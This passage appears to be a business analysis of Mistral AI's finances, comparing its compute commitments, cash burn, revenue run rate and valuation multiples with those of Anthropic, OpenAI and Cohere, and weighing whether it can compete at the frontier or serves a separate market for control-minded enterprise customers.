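Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to spending far more than Mistral. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing by the end of the decade, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Mistral's €4 billion investment programme is worth about $4.6 billion at the August exchange rate.

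Mistral's programme is the smallest of the three relative to sales. It equals four or five years of revenue at the target rate, compared with 13 years for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI. But the gigawatt of capacity Mistral wants by 2030 would cost $50 billion by Mensch's estimate, or 50 years of revenue at $1 billion a year. The three companies' commitments run over different periods, so these multiples are only a rough guide to which company is taking the biggest risk.

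Rijo reports that Anthropic spent about $5.5 billion, or 48% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of Mistral's 2026 equipment budget in under three weeks. The comparison is rough because Anthropic rents most of its computing, while Mistral buys its chips.

Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and stated in its filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. This is good evidence for Mensch's claim that the industry is short of supply, and better than his word alone, because Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate a cost to its new investors. It also helps explain why Microsoft would want Mistral's machines.

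#### Who is losing money

Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The third-quarter loss was about three cents per dollar of revenue and included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 alone, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Noncash accounting charges made up $72.4 billion of that. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed them, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Such charges also made up $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

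OpenAI has ordinary operating losses, which Landymore puts at $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue if that quarter was the third. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

Mistral resembles OpenAI more than Anthropic in this respect. OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is probably around $35 billion, so it is using about $1.30 of cash for each dollar it takes in. Mistral probably needs between €1.50 and €3 for each euro, assuming revenue of €550 million. Much of that pays for equipment that will earn money later. But Mensch's description of Mistral as more conservative than its competitors is true of its total spending, and perhaps of its long-term commitments, but not of its cash spending relative to sales.

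OpenAI has about $130 billion in cash, enough for around three years at this rate. The €3 billion that Mistral raised in September would last about as long at its 2026 rate of spending. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and then raised $81 billion more by listing its shares.

### A company of Mistral's own size

Cohere, a Toronto-based developer, is a fairer comparison in size and aim. Like Mistral, it sells language models mainly to businesses and governments and lets them run the models on their own systems. CNBC reported in February 2026, citing a memo to investors, that Cohere had ended 2025 with about $240 million in annual recurring revenue. Mistral's run rate at the time was about 1.7 times that. Mistral's figure may include one-off consulting fees that Cohere's excludes, so the actual difference could be smaller.

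Two companies on different continents had each reached hundreds of millions of dollars in annual revenue by offering customers more control over their AI. This makes it less likely that Mistral's sales depend only on European politics. But their combined run rate was about $640 million, roughly 2% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. In early 2026, organisations that cared most about control were either few or still buying most of their AI from the two American companies.

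### How much investors pay for each dollar of sales

The table divides each company's valuation by its run rate, using the nearest available figures.

| Company | Early valuation and run rate | Multiple | Later valuation and run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $14 billion, $400 million | 35 | $24 billion, $717 million (estimate) | 34 |
| Anthropic | $380 billion, $14 billion | 27 | $1.5 trillion, $68 billion | 22 |
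| OpenAI | $852 billion, $20 billion | 43 | $1.25 trillion, $50 billion | 25 |
| Cohere | $7 billion, $240 million | 29 | – | – |

Several of these figures need qualification. Mistral's early valuation, like Cohere's, dates from September 2025, four months before the run rate. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, reported by Fortune (2026), dates from February. Your AI Reference (2026) dates OpenAI's $852 billion valuation to March, when its run rate was probably already above $20 billion, so the ratio of 43 is likely too high. OpenAI's later valuation comes from a funding round it was struggling to complete. 虎嗅网 reports that by 6 November OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted.

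Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price on 4 December. At that price, the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualised third-quarter sales. Its sales have probably grown since that quarter, which would lower the multiple.

Mistral's later multiple assumes that its sales were on target in August. The multiple would fall to 24 by December if sales stayed on target, but was well above 34 if they had stalled. Either way, Mistral's investors do not seem to have demanded a discount for its smaller size or slower growth. A faster-growing company normally has a higher multiple, so Mistral's investors must expect it to grow for longer, or value something other than its sales. ASML and Samsung, for example, may value access to its technology.

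PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%, to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion. If Mistral's investors expect the same ratio of valuation to 2030 revenue, its September valuation implies revenue of about $9 billion to $11 billion that year. That is around ten times the December target and requires growth of 72% to 83% a year for four years.

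By Mensch's figures, Mistral would need 435 to 565 megawatts of fully sold capacity to earn that much from hosted models alone, more than twice the 200 megawatts it plans to have by the end of 2027. Licences and services would reduce the requirement. Gross margin also matters, since PitchBook estimates that a margin below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%. Mistral's margin could easily fall below 35% if it left a fifth of its machines idle while prices dropped.

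### Is Mistral too small to build leading models?

The cost of developing a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it. A company with 95 times the sales can therefore spend 95 times as much on research while using the same share of its revenue. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, published by the French programmers' site Developpez.com, attributes Mistral's loss of ground against American and Chinese competitors to a lack of computing power and funding.

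Mistral can clearly afford to train models like Large 4, but its revenue would not cover a training run 50 times larger. Large 4's main training run used about 10 megawatts for two months. At the $10 million per megawatt per year that Mensch gave the deputies, the computing cost only about $17 million, though failed experiments, later training, data and salaries must have cost far more. A run of the same length with 50 times the power would cost about $830 million. That is more than Mistral would recognise in revenue in all of 2026, while Anthropic took in that much every four or five days in the third quarter.

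Money doesn't guarantee a good model, though. OpenAI had $130 billion in the bank and still released a model that disappointed its customers. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Chinese developers have also produced open models that beat Mistral's on several tests, despite having less access to advanced chips. But neither case shows that a developer can stay at the front for years with around a hundredth of the leader's income, and so far no company of Mistral's size has done it.

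### Is it in a different market?

The opposing view is that Mistral doesn't need to keep its models among the most capable. Paul Murphy, an early investor in the company and a former partner at Lightspeed, argued in September that it is trying to do something different from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Mistral's first investor says it is "uniquely positioned"* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Murphy thinks meeting businesses' needs matters more than getting the highest benchmark scores, and that he sees Mistral as a Western counterpart to China's open-weight developers. Mistral AI makes a similar argument, saying that organisations used to ask who could build the most powerful model and now ask how to use AI without giving up control of it.

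Murphy and Mistral both have an interest in this being true. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) is more careful, and says the next few years will show whether the argument is analysis or marketing. TNW treats Mistral's customer list as the evidence for it, since companies such as Airbus, ASML and HSBC care a great deal about where a model runs. The contracts show that large, demanding organisations will pay for control. But a company can buy Mistral's models for its confidential work and Anthropic's for its programmers, and the customer list doesn't show how each company divides its budget.

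Mistral's plans suggest that its size matters. The September announcement put frontier research first among the uses of the €3 billion, and a month later Mensch promised to catch up with the American leaders. Mistral would have less reason to do either if it could do well with second-rate models.

Mistral's claim to be "uniquely positioned" is also becoming harder to defend. Mistral says it is the only AI company building open-weight models, the infrastructure to run them and the products on top, but Google already published open models and owned an enormous cloud business when Mistral wrote that. In the first week of December, Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, which Forlini says users received well. A bank that mainly wants a model it can download, adapt and keep now has a Western alternative from a much richer supplier, though a European ministry that refuses to depend on any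 American company won't be interested.

The argument that Mistral serves a different market is convincing for perhaps the next year or two. A billion dollars is less than 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell together, and Mistral can find that much among customers who want a European supplier or need to run models themselves. The argument is much less convincing for the $9 billion to $11 billion in revenue that the company's valuation seems to imply by 2030. To sell that much, Mistral would probably have to win programming and other demanding work from customers who are free to choose an American model, and its smaller research budget will be a disadvantage in that competition.
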